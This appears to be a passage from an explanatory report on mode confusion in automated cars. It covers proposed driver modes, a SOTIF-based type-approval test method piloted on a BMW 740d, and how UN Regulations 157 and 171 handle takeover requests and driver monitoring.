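Van Nes and colleagues think the SAE levels are a bad basis for explaining a car's automation to its driver. In their view, she mainly needs to know whether she is responsible and, if not, how long she can stop paying attention. They propose three modes. In "Continuous Mediation" the driver is always in charge, whatever assistance is on. In "Driver in Stand-By" she can do other things briefly but must be able to resume control within a few seconds. In "Time to Sleep" she can disengage for a long time, perhaps for hours.

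The modes also have a fixed order. A driver leaving Time to Sleep moves to Stand-By and then to Continuous Mediation, so she should never go directly from sleeping to driving. Van Grondelle and colleagues add that every transfer should follow the same sequence of signals and that mode colours should mean the same thing in every brand of car. Their design uses amber light for assisted driving and purple for "piloted" driving. A colour with different meanings in different brands could confuse anyone who borrows or rents a car, although manufacturers want their cars to feel distinctive.

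The prototype also shows how hard it is to reduce the number of modes. Stand-By and Time to Sleep are both labelled "piloted", but the driver has seconds to respond in Stand-By and minutes in Time to Sleep, and has to look at the time display to tell them apart. In the Swedish trial, the car also moved between these two modes without requiring confirmation, which is an indirect mode change, one of the design features that Leveson's group associated with mode confusion.

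In interviews, ten participants said that people might mix up the levels and not realise they were responsible for something. Seven liked the coloured lights, especially those in the steering wheel, while others found the lights annoying. Several wanted all the information in the instrument cluster because they easily missed messages on another screen. These are opinions about a prototype, but a designer could act on the complaint about missed messages.

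### Testing a production car for mode confusion

A regulator could also look for confusing designs before a car goes on sale. The Dutch infrastructure ministry was considering adding human factors to type approval, the checks a model must pass before it can be sold, and commissioned TNO to find out whether the SOTIF standard could help. Van der Ploeg and colleagues adapted the standard into a method that an approval authority could use:

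1. List the car's modes, its controls and the ways it gives the driver information.
2. Find the conditions in which each mode works, mainly from the owner's manual.
3. Draw a diagram of all the possible changes between modes.
4. For each change, draw every signal that passes between the driver and the car.
5. Ask whether each signal could fail to arrive, go unnoticed or be misunderstood.
6. Design a test for each possible failure, then try it on the real car.

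Step 5 applies in both directions, because a car can also misinterpret its driver's input. Before driving the BMW 740d, the team had listed the possibility that the car would register a driver's takeover input without accepting it. On the road, this happened to the driver who pressed the accelerator without gripping the wheel firmly. The method let the team predict this type of failure, but not the traffic conditions that would cause it.

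The pilot concentrated on two changes, from hands-on to hands-off Level 2 driving and from Level 3 back to manual control. Preparing the diagrams exposed some problems. The car's manual was unclear about which mode the car would enter after Level 3, so the testers had to find out by driving it. The car returned to manual control, which most people expect after a takeover request, judging by Kim and colleagues' survey. According to the manual, lights in the steering wheel would also glow green during assisted driving. The testers had switched this option on, but the wheel lit up only for takeover requests.

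Level 3 had more than 30 operating conditions, including a traffic queue, a dry road, mobile phone reception, enough washer fluid and a driver without gloves. No driver can keep track of them all, so drivers have to rely on the car to signal when the mode is available and when it is about to end.

The pilot shows that the method can find real problems, but not that it finds most of them. Van der Ploeg and colleagues examined only some changes of mode, and confusion can also begin while the mode stays the same. They did not estimate how likely each problem was or how much harm it might cause. An experienced tester may also overlook something that would confuse a new owner. Van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest that an authority could instead require the manufacturer to prove that the listed problems do not occur. This would reduce the authority's testing, but the proof would still depend on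 how complete the list was.

The road safety institute SWOV recreated potentially confusing situations from two production cars in a virtual-reality simulator, then froze the scene and asked participants which mode they thought was on. Van der Ploeg and colleagues call the results promising. The method would work well alongside road tests, which would find problems in the real car so that frozen scenes could measure how many drivers those problems confuse.

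### The United Nations rules

Two UN regulations set requirements for the systems in the BMW. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, and Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers driver assistance at Level 2. Neither applies in the United States, where the Ford and Tesla crashes happened.

Under Regulation 157, if the car has to give up control because of an expected event, such as the end of an approved stretch of motorway, it must issue the request early enough to stop before it if nobody responds. For an unexpected event, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. The driver normally gets at least 10 seconds before the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, but after a severe failure the manoeuvre can start at once.

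For expected events, this rule leaves enough margin for both a response and a stop, which a fair transfer requires. At 60 km/h, the BMW's limit for Level 3, a car travels 167 metres in 10 seconds and another 46 metres if it then brakes at a moderate 3 metres per second squared. It would have to issue the request at least 213 metres before the event. At 130 km/h, the distance would be about 580 metres. Unexpected events are harder to handle because the car cannot issue a request before its sensors detect the hazard.

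Ten seconds is also slightly longer than the average budget researchers have recommended, but a few drivers in the British simulator study needed more.

The regulation is also strict about what counts as taking over. Its rule that the accelerator works only if the driver is holding the wheel prevents a stray foot from ending the automation while nobody is steering. Van der Ploeg and colleagues point out that if the BMW was wrong to ignore its driver, the regulation itself is a possible cause of mode confusion.

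Regulation 171 gives the driver no comparable period to take over, because she is assumed to be ready all the time. Instead, the car must monitor whether she is engaged, warn her with increasing urgency if she is not, and stop if she still doesn't respond.

| Failure | Regulation 157 (Level 3) | Regulation 171 (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair transition | Covers it partly, with a minimum response time. Slow drivers and sudden failures remain a problem. | Tries to keep the driver attentive, but guarantees no warning before she has to act. |
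| Stuck in transition | Ends an unanswered request with a minimal risk manoeuvre. The car may stop in a traffic lane. | Ends repeated unanswered warnings with a stop, which carries the same risk. |
| Mode confusion | Requires the car to show its status, but does not ensure that the driver understands it or knows which input will end the mode. | Also requires status information, but an attentive driver can still misjudge what the system will do. |

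The drivers who hit the obstacle in Victor and colleagues' experiments had their eyes on the road, so they would probably have satisfied a monitor of the kind Regulation 171 requires. The monitoring required by both regulations is better at detecting an absent or inattentive driver than one who is mistaken about what the car will do.

The UN's vehicle regulators have also been preparing a broader regulation on automated driving systems, which they planned to adopt in June 2026. UN vehicle regulations normally take at least six months to come into force after adoption, so even if adopted on schedule, this one would not have been in force at the start of December 2026. It covers more than motorway lane keeping and includes vehicles with no driver on board. A rule that depends on someone gripping the wheel cannot work for those vehicles, and the regulator has to decide how long a car may stand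 in the road while it waits for a remote operator to respond.
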